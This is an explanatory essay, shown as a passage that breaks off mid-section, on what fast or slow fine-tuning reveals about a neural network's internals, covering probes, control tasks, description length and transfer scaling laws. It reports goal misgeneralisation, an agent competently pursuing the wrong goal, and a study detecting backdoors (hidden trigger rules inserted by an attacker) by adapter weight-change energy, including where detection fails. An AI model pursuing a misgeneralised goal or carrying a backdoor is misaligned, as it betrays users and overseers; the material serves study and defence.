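# What the speed of adaptation shows about the inside of a trained neural network

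## The inference from fast adaptation to internal structure

Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that earlier training has on how a neural network learns a new task. A network that has learned one task often learns a related one from fewer examples, or in fewer training steps, than a network trained from scratch. Researchers use this speed as evidence about what the first training left inside the network: features, a model of the process that generates the data, an algorithm, or knowledge that someone had tried to remove. They have to train the network further and measure how quickly it learns, but they don't need to understand its individual weights.

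*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example. The researchers trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 31 (arithmetic on a clock with 31 hours). Two versions of the training procedure produced networks with similar accuracy on sums held back from training, 99.8 and 97.6 per cent. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on subtraction. On average, the first reached 90 per cent accuracy after 640 epochs (passes through the training data) and the second after 1,540. Networks starting from random weights took 1,410.

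Sager and colleagues found the same algorithm inside both networks, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the fast network had grasped how modular arithmetic works and the slow one had only memorised sums. The networks differed in how many neurons carried out the algorithm. In the first hidden layer, which has 256 neurons, the computation was spread over the equivalent of about 154 in the fast network and about 254 in the slow one.

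### Basic terms

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the chain, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results for one input. During training, an optimiser works out how the error on a batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

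Pretraining is a network's first training, before it is adapted to the task of interest. Fine-tuning is further training of some or all of the pretrained weights on a new task. In full fine-tuning, all the weights can change. Alternatively, the experimenter can freeze the earlier layers, holding their weights fixed, and train only a new output layer on their activations. If the new layer learns the task quickly, the frozen layers were already producing activations from which a simple rule can compute the answer. Layers with random weights sometimes do this too, so the test needs a comparison with an untrained network. Fast full fine-tuning does not show that the pretrained network already produced such activations, because they may have developed during fine-tuning.

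A linear probe uses nearly the same method for a different purpose. The experimenter freezes a network, collects its activations on many inputs, and fits a linear predictor of some quantity, such as the position of a piece on a game board. If the predictor does well on new inputs, the activations contain the quantity in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes may also succeed for many different descriptions of the same situation, in which case their success doesn't show which description the network relies on. Adaptation experiments instead examine the network's behaviour on a new task when it has little data to learn from.

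Meta-learning trains a network to adapt quickly, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, the network adapts to a single task from a few examples. The outer loop runs over many tasks and changes the inner loop's starting point, commonly the initial weights, so that the next round of adaptation ends with a lower error. A network can also improve at a task with its weights fixed, by using examples or feedback in its input, which is called in-context adaptation. In all these settings, adaptation speed means how few examples, steps or bits a network needs to reach a stated performance.

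### Representation, algorithm and circuit

The internal structure inferred from fast adaptation can mean at least three things. A representation is the way activations encode some property of the input. An algorithm is the procedure that turns the input into the output. A circuit is the particular set of neurons, weights and, in some architectures, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) that carries out this procedure.

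Addition on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2, shows how different algorithms can compute the same function. A network could store the answers for all 144 pairs of hours. It could also turn each number into an angle (240 degrees for 8 and 180 for 6), add the angles to get 420, subtract a full turn and read the remaining 60 degrees as 2 o'clock. A third method marks both hours on the clock face and finds the midpoint of the straight line between them. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 from the centre, at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 again. This method fails for hours directly opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A clock with an odd number of hours has no such pairs, so all three methods agree on every sum.

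Trained networks use both geometric methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls adding angles the Clock and using the midpoint the Pizza. It reports that networks of similar design can learn either method. As the experimenters varied a network's width and the strength of its attention, the algorithm it learned switched sharply from one to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

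How much the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network implement approximate versions of one scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. A claim that two networks use the same algorithm, or different ones, should therefore specify the level of description. Networks can also share a representation even if their algorithms differ. For example, a linear probe for positions on a circle could succeed on both Clock and Pizza networks.

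The clock example also shows why adaptation speed might reveal a network's structure. To switch from addition to subtraction, the network with the stored table has to replace 120 of its 144 answers (the other 24 stay the same, because subtracting 6 or 12 hours gives the same hour as adding them). The network that adds angles only has to reverse the direction of one angle and can reuse everything else it learned, so it should adapt faster. But the two networks of Sager and colleagues both add angles, and only one of them learned subtraction quickly, so speed must also depend on something besides whether a network adds angles.

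### The three premises

Written out, the argument from speed to structure needs three premises:

1. The pretrained network adapts faster than a matched control.
2. The difference comes from something the network learned in pretraining.
3. That something is the proposed structure, and not another one that predicts the same speed.

The first premise is tested by measurement, usually against a from-scratch network, which has the same architecture and is trained on the new task from random initial weights with the same data and optimiser. Comparing two pretrained networks with each other doesn't show whether pretraining helped either one. When Sager and colleagues moved their addition networks to multiplication, the first kind took 1,800 epochs and the second took 1,940. From-scratch networks took 1,200, so pretraining had slowed both kinds down. Multiplication does not share the representation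 that addition relies on.

Even if the pretrained network adapts clearly faster than the control, that does not establish the second premise, because pretraining also changes a network in ways that have little to do with content. It changes weight statistics, such as the mean and variance of the weights in each layer, and a researcher can copy these into a fresh network without copying any learned features. If the fresh network then adapts just as fast, the speed came from well-scaled weights. Pretraining can also change a network's plasticity, which is its general ability to keep learning. A from-scratch control does not separate these effects from learned content, so ruling them out requires further controls.

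Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. The fast network had learned the algorithm for modular addition, but the slow network had too, so the algorithm alone cannot explain why the fast one took only 640 epochs. Shortcuts also make it hard to tell what caused fast adaptation. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) distinguishes a strongly relevant capability, which extracts a feature that causally matters for the new task, from a weakly relevant one, which extracts a spurious attribute that happens to correlate with the right answer in the fine-tuning data. Either can produce fast learning on that data, so exposing the shortcut requires inputs on which the spurious attribute does not go with the right answer.

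Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the weight of the third premise easy to calculate. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the result = odds before × P(fast | structure present) ÷ P(fast | structure absent)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a network with the proposed structure would adapt fast, divided by the probability that a network without it would. Suppose the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.6, because well-scaled weights or some other learned feature would often make adaptation fast too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. After seeing fast adaptation, a researcher who began at even odds that the structure was present ends at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. One who began at 20 per cent ends at about 27 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an experiment can come out as a hypothesis predicted and still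 provide little support for it.

Lowering the denominator can increase the likelihood ratio much more than raising the 0.9, which can only go up to 1. Going from even odds to 90 per cent takes a ratio of 9, so the rivals would have to produce fast adaptation only about one time in ten. A good experiment therefore uses a new task on which a network without the structure should adapt slowly. Repeating a poorly chosen experiment with more random seeds makes the first premise more secure but not the third, because the rival explanation predicts the same result with every seed.

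### From slow adaptation to absence

Researchers also argue in the other direction, inferring from slow adaptation that a network lacks a particular structure. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets, and it was accurate even for solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of force vectors. The forces it then predicted followed no sensible law of gravity, and the researchers concluded that it lacked an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics, meaning a tendency to prefer Newtonian generalisations over others that fit the same data. Their evidence is poor generalisation from a small dataset, which is closely related to slow learning. Their conclusion is about how the network extrapolates, which is a narrower claim than saying that its activations contain no trace of the Newtonian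 quantities.

With the probabilities used above, a slow result is more informative than a fast one. Slow adaptation has probability 0.1 if the structure is present and 0.4 if it is absent, so even odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. This depends heavily on the assumption that a network with the structure would adapt fast with probability 0.9. If the true figure were 0.65, even odds would fall only to about 47 per cent. The second addition network is a reason to be cautious about the higher figure. It had a working algorithm for modular addition, built on the same frequencies that subtraction uses, but it learned subtraction no faster than an untrained network.

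### Capability as what a model can quickly learn

Some researchers have gone further and made quick adaptation part of the definition of a capability. One motive was goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level. Calling this a failure of goals requires some way to tell that the skill survived. Langosco and colleagues judged this from behaviour alone, by testing whether the agent's path was more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking policies than under a mixture of arbitrary ones.

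Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, instead defined capability by adaptation speed. They count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if it "can be quickly tuned" to perform the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They called the definition provisional and hoped for a better one.

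They took the idea from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), whose *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* tested the code-writing model Codex. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, and Chen and colleagues wanted to establish that it was capable of better. They described a capability as a "possibly latent" capacity and gave only sufficient conditions for having one. A model is capable of a task if prompting, surgery on the model, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used can get it to do the task, or if it can do another task that requires doing the first.

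Chen and colleagues compare the fine-tuning data with the pretraining data. By that standard almost any easy task would count, even if a fresh network could learn it from the same thousand examples. Shah and colleagues later added a comparison with learning from scratch, which excludes such tasks. Chen and colleagues' version is also somewhat circular, because it admits only techniques that harness latent capabilities and do not add new ones, and whether fine-tuning harnessed a capability or added one is usually the question. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls the alternatives eliciting and teaching, notes that either can improve accuracy as the data grow, and proposes to distinguish them by how many bits of information the weights absorb during training.

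*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a different definition, under which a capability is latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. If a network learns a task from fifty examples when an untrained network would need fifty thousand, it has the capability according to Shah and colleagues but lacks it under this definition. The disagreement is about what "capability" means, but it matters when someone reports that a model has or lacks a dangerous skill.

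Quick tuning is useful as a working definition of capability because anyone who can train the model can apply it. However, it sets no threshold for "quickly" and leaves the mechanism open. A model could qualify because it has a reusable representation, a complete algorithm, a convenient circuit or well-scaled weights. Under this definition, the first of the two addition networks counts as capable of subtraction, because it took 640 epochs to learn it, compared with 1,410 from scratch. The second took 1,540 epochs and does not count as capable, although both networks add by the same algorithm.

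## Measuring adaptation speed

To compare how fast two networks learn, researchers have to choose what to count and when to stop, and these choices can change which network is faster. They count training steps, examples, adjustable parameters or bits, and they stop at a chosen accuracy, a chosen loss (the penalty that training reduces) or the end of the dataset.

### Steps and examples to a threshold

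The simplest measure is the number of training steps a network takes to reach a fixed level of performance. A step is one update of the weights on one batch of examples. Sager and colleagues used a larger unit when they reported 640 epochs for subtraction. All the training data is available from the start, and the network can train on it repeatedly.

Counting examples requires a different experiment, in which the researcher trains separate copies of the network on datasets of increasing size, lets each copy train until it stops improving, and records the smallest dataset that is enough to learn the task. The number of steps measures computation, while the number of examples measures how much information about the task the network needs. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may double the number of steps without changing the number of examples. Both counts can also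 measure relearning, when a network recovers something it has lost.

Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, counted both demonstrations and training steps for six pretrained models that control simulated robots from camera images and written instructions. Two came from Physical Intelligence (π0 and π0.5) and four from Nvidia's GR00T series. On tasks that varied the layout of objects, five of the six reached 97 to 99 per cent success after fine-tuning on all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, the same five ranged from 31 to 94 per cent. π0.5 and π0 finished within one percentage point of each other on these tasks, but π0.5 passed 80 per cent after 400 steps and π0 after 2,000.

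Performance before fine-tuning was no better a guide. Nvidia reported that each new GR00T model did better than the last without adaptation, but with 25 demonstrations of the layout tasks, the older N1.5 succeeded in 44.8 per cent of trials, N1.6 in 4.5 per cent and N1.7 in 27.5 per cent. The results also depended on which weights were trained. When Chand and Villa Floran froze the part of each model that processes images and language, π0 and π0.5 lost 23 points on the layout tasks and their scores became almost equal, while the scores of N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 changed by at most 6 points. The study did not include models trained from scratch as controls.

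*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented example to show that the ranking of two representations can depend on the accuracy threshold. The task is to say whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. One representation is the right answer with random errors in, say, 10 per cent of cases. A learner that copies it reaches 90 per cent accuracy almost at once and never improves. The other representation is the raw input of *d* bits. A learner that solves linear equations needs *d* independent examples to identify the subset, and then makes no mistakes. The learner with the noisy answer therefore reaches a threshold of 85 per cent much sooner, but only the learner with the raw input reaches 95 per cent.

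### Number of trainable parameters

Another measure is how many numbers training has to adjust. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to language models from 2018 to 2020. They restricted fine-tuning to weights of the form

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is all the pretrained weights, *z* is a short list of *d* adjustable numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads any change in *z* over all the weights. Training changes only *z*. The researchers tried many values of *d* to find the smallest one that gave 90 per cent of the full fine-tuning score. They call this value the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy, the target is 76.5 per cent.

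The model RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 adjustable numbers to recognise paraphrases. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks at intervals during pretraining. It kept falling, although pretraining never used those tasks. They interpret the intrinsic dimension as a description length. Anyone who has the pretrained weights and the random seed can rebuild the fine-tuned paraphrase model from about 200 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte.

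The ranking of two models can depend on the form of the projection. In the direct version, BERT-Base needed 1,861 numbers for the paraphrase task and the larger BERT-Large needed 2,493. In a second version, which uses a few of the *d* numbers to scale the change in each layer separately, BERT-Base needed 1,608 and BERT-Large only 1,037. The target score also varies by model, because a model that does badly after full fine-tuning has a lower score to match.

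A low intrinsic dimension means that good solutions lie close enough to the pretrained weights that training can reach one by moving only along a small set of random directions. It does not show how many steps or examples training takes, or which features the solution uses.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining in units of the new task's own data. They fine-tuned transformers on Python code after pretraining them on English text, and trained others on Python from scratch. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. Subtracting the Python used in fine-tuning gives the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

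D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of weights, excluding the vocabulary and position tables. For models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a transfer, D_T, of about 140 million characters. The value measured for that model was nearer 300 million, so the fit is rough at that point. Ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by about 1.5, and ten times as many weights multiplies it by about 2.4. Because D_T grows more slowly than D_F, the benefit of pretraining shrinks relative to the amount of fine-tuning data as that amount increases.

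Hernandez and colleagues think that α measures how close two kinds of data are, with smaller values meaning closer. When they replaced half the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and *k* rose elevenfold, while β did not change. They suggest that β depends only on the architecture and the target data. The evidence for both interpretations comes from a single target, Python.

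The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining on English text came from the text itself, not from Python already mixed into it. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3 per cent of their text. The researchers therefore added that much Python to the pretraining data. If stray Python had explained all of the transfer, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times.

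With abundant data, small models pretrained on text did worse than those trained from scratch. They never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the Python that a from-scratch model needs to come close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. Pretraining could therefore help one of these models on a small dataset but harm it on a large one. The team took its training settings from earlier work on training from scratch and tried only a few other learning rates, so better settings might remove the effect.

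Their formula leaves out the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes it, using a language model with 2.8 billion weights. Its formula for the loss after *p* units of pretraining and *f* units of fine-tuning data is

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where the exponents are new ones, fitted to this formula. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. G, the transfer gap, is what remains inside the brackets however long pretraining continues. If G is large, more pretraining of the same kind cannot make the new task cheap to learn. Other formulas may well fit the same data better, as the study acknowledges.

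### Learning speed as description length

A measurement in bits combines the speed of learning and the final performance in one number. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces the underlying principle to Jorma Rissanen, who proposed in 1978 that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a list of inputs, but only the sender has the labels. They hold identical copies of a network and have agreed on how to train it. An efficient code spends −log₂ *p* bits on a label to which the network gave probability *p*, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit. The sender transmits the first label using the network's initial prediction. Both sides then train their copies on that example and get the same new weights, which they use to encode the second label,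 and so on. The total is

−log₂ p₀(y₁|x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂|x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ|xₙ)

where pᵢ stands for the network's predictions after training on the first *i* examples. This is the online code length. The sender never has to transmit any weights, because the receiver can reproduce them.

The average code length of each label is therefore the loss on a new example at that stage of training. A learning curve plots this loss against the number of examples seen, and the online code length is the area under the curve. If a network learns from fewer examples, its loss falls earlier and its code is shorter.

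In a hypothetical task with 1,000 binary labels, a pretrained network predicts the first 100 labels no better than chance, which takes 1 bit per label. It then learns the task well enough to encode each of the other 900 in 0.2 bits, which means giving the right label a probability of about 0.87. Its code length is 100 + 180 = 280 bits. A fresh network of the same design needs 500 examples to reach the same level, so its code length is 500 + 100 = 600 bits. Both networks end with the same loss, but pretraining shortens the code by 320 bits.

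Adding these logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the pretrained network gave the whole sequence of labels 2³²⁰ times as much probability as the fresh one did. This is overwhelming evidence that the pretrained network suits the task better, but it doesn't show why, because any other starting weights that produced the same learning curve would have saved the same 320 bits. The calculation also doesn't count the bits needed to send the pretrained weights, since the sender and the receiver already have them.

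Part of each code length has nothing to do with learning. Even after a network has learned the task, encoding each label still takes 0.2 bits, or 200 bits for all 1,000 labels. The remaining bits, 80 for the pretrained network and 400 for the fresh one, are the extra bits needed while the network was still learning. With 10,000 labels, the totals would be 2,080 and 2,400 bits, which are proportionally much closer even though neither network learned any differently.

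Whitney and colleagues remove this dependence on the size of the dataset. The researcher first chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The surplus description length is then

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the average loss after *i* examples. In the worked example, with ε at 0.2 bits, the surplus is 80 bits for one network and 400 for the other, however many labels follow. A simpler measure, the ε sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to bring the average loss down to ε, here 100 and 500. If the dataset runs out first, both measures give only a lower bound.

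They compared the measures on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by training a small classifier on each of three representations. The first came from an image network pretrained on photographs, the second was the raw pixels, and the third was the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Losses and code lengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Measure | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
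|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Code length, 60 examples | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss after 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Code length, 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Examples to reach a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 examples, the autoencoder comes first on both loss and code length, although no representation comes close to solving the task. With the larger dataset, it is last on loss but second on code length, because its early progress still counts towards the total. The surplus measures give no ranking at 60 examples, but they still depend on the classifier and how the researcher trains it.

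### Description-length probes and control tasks

A probe is also a learner, so a high score may reflect what the probe can learn for itself more than what the frozen network supplies. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of the word "walk". A probe might learn that this word is usually a verb without using anything the network encodes about its role in the sentence. To test for this, the paper uses a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then labels a text with these tags. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective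 than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured probes by code length instead of accuracy. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a two-hidden-layer network. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7 per cent on real tags and 96.3 per cent on random ones, so the random tags seemed easier to extract. But the online code was much longer for the random tags, at 302,000 bits, than for the real ones, at 173,000. The probe could memorise the random tags, but it needed many more examples to do so. Across ten versions of the probe on this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while code length ranked them correctly every time.

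Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above its lowest layer. Probes on the first layer above it scored 97.8 per cent on parts of speech with the trained weights and 95.7 per cent with the random ones. The online code showed a far clearer difference, at 192,000 bits with the trained weights and 294,000 with the random ones. The trained network did not always have the shorter code. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists the variational and online codes as the two standard methods. In a task about which phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the top layer was slightly longer with trained weights (56,800 bits) than with random ones (54,300), while the online code was shorter with trained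 weights.

A weakness of control tasks is that they assume the network's activations contain nothing that would help predict random tags, so they credit any success to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, would rank it as the worst probe in the study, although it did best on the paper's other tests. Activations usually reveal which word the network is processing, and a random tag depends only on the word, so a good representation can also raise the control score.

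A control is most useful when it tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. For the control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, for which chance is 0.5. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity,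 meaning a small advantage over the control, leaves it unclear whether the probe used spurious features.

### The dispute over frozen language transformers

The choice of learning rate can invalidate a comparison that looks well controlled. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer trained on English text, and froze its attention and feedforward layers. They trained only new input and output layers, the position embeddings and the scaling parameters of the normalisation layers. The tasks had little to do with language and included numerical computation, image classification and predicting how proteins fold.

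The frozen model did about as well as transformers fully trained from scratch. Lu and colleagues suggested that training on language had given the attention layers a general ability to process sequences. This would be a strong result about internal structure, because the attention weights never changed.

Rothermel and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021) and concluded that the result came from a failure to tune the learning rates. A learning rate that works for training a few small layers can be far too large for training every weight in a transformer. A transformer trained in full then does badly for a reason unrelated to what the network it is compared with has learned. Once Rothermel and colleagues had tuned the learning rate properly, on every task they tried, pretrained transformers matched or beat transformers trained from scratch,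 but only if they fine-tuned the whole model.

Language pretraining therefore did help with other kinds of data, as originally found, but the evidence that the frozen layers were sufficient did not hold up. The remaining advantage appeared under full fine-tuning, which is much weaker evidence about the pretrained layers. The same concern applies to other comparisons of speed. For example, Chand and Villa Floran used a learning rate five times as high for the π models as for GR00T, and they treat their comparison of the two families as only indicative.

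### Untrained networks as controls

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas showed how much a frozen network can do without pretraining. They gave small transformers random weights and trained only the embeddings, which turn each input symbol into a list of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final activations into a prediction.

These random transformers consistently reached perfect accuracy on all four of the study's algorithmic tasks across ten random starts. They sometimes beat fully trained recurrent networks, an older design. Zhong and Andreas generally had to train both the embeddings and the unembedding. The random transformers' attention patterns were also interpretable, and the researchers found mechanisms similar to those in fully trained transformers.

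A random network can already do many computations by chance, and trained embeddings can pick out useful ones. So if a frozen pretrained network learns an algorithmic task through new input and output layers, that does not by itself show that pretraining put the algorithm there. Showing that would require the pretrained network to learn from fewer examples than a random network with the same layers frozen, or to succeed at a task the random one cannot do.

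In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) used an untrained control for a related measure, the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They wanted to find backdoors, hidden rules that make a model give an attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears in the input. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network, and divided the size of the resulting change by the size of the original weights, a ratio they call the energy. They hypothesize that a network needs less energy to adapt to content for which it already has internal structure.

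Trained image classifiers needed less energy for familiar kinds of image than for unfamiliar images or random noise. The energy separated familiar from unfamiliar content with an AUROC of 0.83 in ResNet-18 and 0.99 in VGG-19. The classifiers needed about the same energy for training images as for new images of the same class, so the measure reflected familiarity with a kind of content more than memory of particular images.

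Arazzi and Nocera then ran the same procedure on networks with random weights, and the AUROC fell to 0.21 and 0.25. They describe these values as chance, but chance is 0.5. Values this low mean the untrained networks tended to need *less* energy for unfamiliar content. In VGG-19, noise needed an energy of 0.010 and every kind of image needed 0.017. The control still supports their main claim, because the untrained networks tend to reverse the ordering found in the trained ones, so that ordering cannot be a general property of the architecture. With only ten batches of each kind, the exact figures are uncertain.

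The control also shows that only the order of the energies within one network is informative, and that comparing energies between networks can mislead. The untrained ResNet-18 needed an energy of about 0.007 for all the images, while the trained one needed about 0.05. Comparing these figures directly would imply that the untrained network was more familiar with every image.

Even that order did not always mean the same thing. On tasks with 10 to 100 classes, the class that a backdoor pointed to usually needed little energy, and a rule combining low energy with the direction of the weight change ranked it first in 86.7 per cent of cases. On a task with 200 classes, the target class needed unusually high energy, and the same rule ranked it 180th in one network and 132nd in another. Arazzi and Nocera attribute the reversal to the larger share of poisoned images in the target class relative to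 the others. When they used larger adapters and changed the rule to treat either extreme as suspicious, the target ranked first in one network and second in the other. The new rule did worse on the original tasks, so an auditor would need to know in advance whether low or high energy was the warning sign.

An untrained network also differs from a trained one in its weight statistics, which this control does not match.

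## Learned features and favourable starting weights

A pretrained network may learn a new task quickly because it already computes something the task requires. For example, a network that has learned to recognise cats may have detectors for fur and pointed ears, which would also help it to recognise foxes. Solving a new task with representations learned in pretraining is called feature reuse. The network may also learn quickly because pretraining left it with well-scaled weights, which are easier to train regardless of what they compute.

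Most of the experiments that separate these explanations used image classifiers. Researchers copied only some of the pretrained layers, scrambled the new task's images, or drew fresh weights that shared only a few properties with the pretrained ones.

### Copying some of the layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how well the features in each layer transfer. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves, A and B. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network (a design that slides small filters across the image) on each half. They then copied the first *n* layers of the network trained on A into a new network, gave the other layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. They froze the copied layers in one version and fine-tuned them in the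 other.

If accuracy falls when the copied layers are frozen, that could mean their features are specific to A. To test this, Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first *n* layers of the network trained on B, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B again. The frozen features must suit B, because they came from a network that had already learned it.

With one or two frozen layers, copies from either network did about as well as a network trained on B in the ordinary way, which reached 62.5 per cent accuracy. With three to six frozen layers, even the copies from B did worse, especially with four or five. The researchers attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had developed together, and training the upper layers alone did not recover weights that worked with the frozen ones. Broken co-adaptation also caused most of the drop in accuracy for copies from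 A with up to five frozen layers. With six or seven, when copies from B nearly matched the ordinary network again, the drop for copies from A came mainly from features specific to A.

Without the same-task control, the researchers could have concluded that the fourth and fifth layers contained little of use for B. Poor performance with frozen layers is therefore weak evidence that useful features are absent. But co-adaptation does not always matter. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) froze the lower layers of ImageNet networks and trained the upper ones on medical images. Starting the upper layers from pretrained rather than random weights made little difference. They suggest that the upper layers have to change so much for medical images that training finds a suitable combination from either starting point.

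Features transferred less well between dissimilar tasks. Freezing seven transferred layers lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points when Yosinski and colleagues split the classes at random, and by 25 when they put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other. Frozen random filters did worse than even the features from the dissimilar task, and accuracy was close to chance with three or more random layers. The random transformers that Zhong and Andreas tested did much better on algorithmic tasks, so the value of random layers depends on the architecture and the task.

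When Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned the layers copied from A, the networks ended up 1.6 per cent more accurate on average than those trained on B from scratch. Networks with fine-tuned layers copied from B trained for the same total time without this gain, so longer training does not explain it. These accuracies were measured at the end of training, so they don't show how quickly each network learned.

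Raghu and colleagues copied different numbers of layers from a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUROC of 0.91 at detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Copying the first layer gave the largest single gain in speed, although each later addition was a block of several layers. They then replaced the first layer with Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that respond to edges. First layers trained on photographs usually learn similar filters, but Raghu and colleagues generated theirs from a formula. The synthetic filters worked as well as the pretrained ones, so the benefit of the first layer did not depend on its exact pretrained weights.

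Features can also develop quickly during fine-tuning. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (*Visualizing Transfer Learning*, 2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet network on celebrity faces and generated images that strongly activated groups of neurons. The lower layers mostly just adjusted their colours. Some middle-layer detectors for parts of animal faces turned into detectors for human ones, which looks like feature reuse. But other facial features appeared after training on only 100 to 600 images, and the researchers rarely found close matches for them in the upper layers of the pretrained network, so they concluded that the network had learned these features during fine-tuning. However, they judged the images by eye, and such images show only part of what a neuron responds to.

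### Fine-tuning on shuffled images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested whether pretraining still helps when its visual features are useless. They compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with one trained from scratch. The new tasks used photographs of objects, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays, with 50,000 training images each. The pretrained network learned faster on all four, although X-rays and hand drawings look little like ImageNet photographs.

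The researchers then cut the 224-by-224-pixel images into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks at random. Large blocks still contain recognisable parts of objects, but shrinking them destroys first the shapes and then the textures and edges. When each block is a single pixel, only the collection of colours remains. In the most extreme version, the researchers shuffled the red, green and blue values independently, so even the colours of individual pixels were lost.

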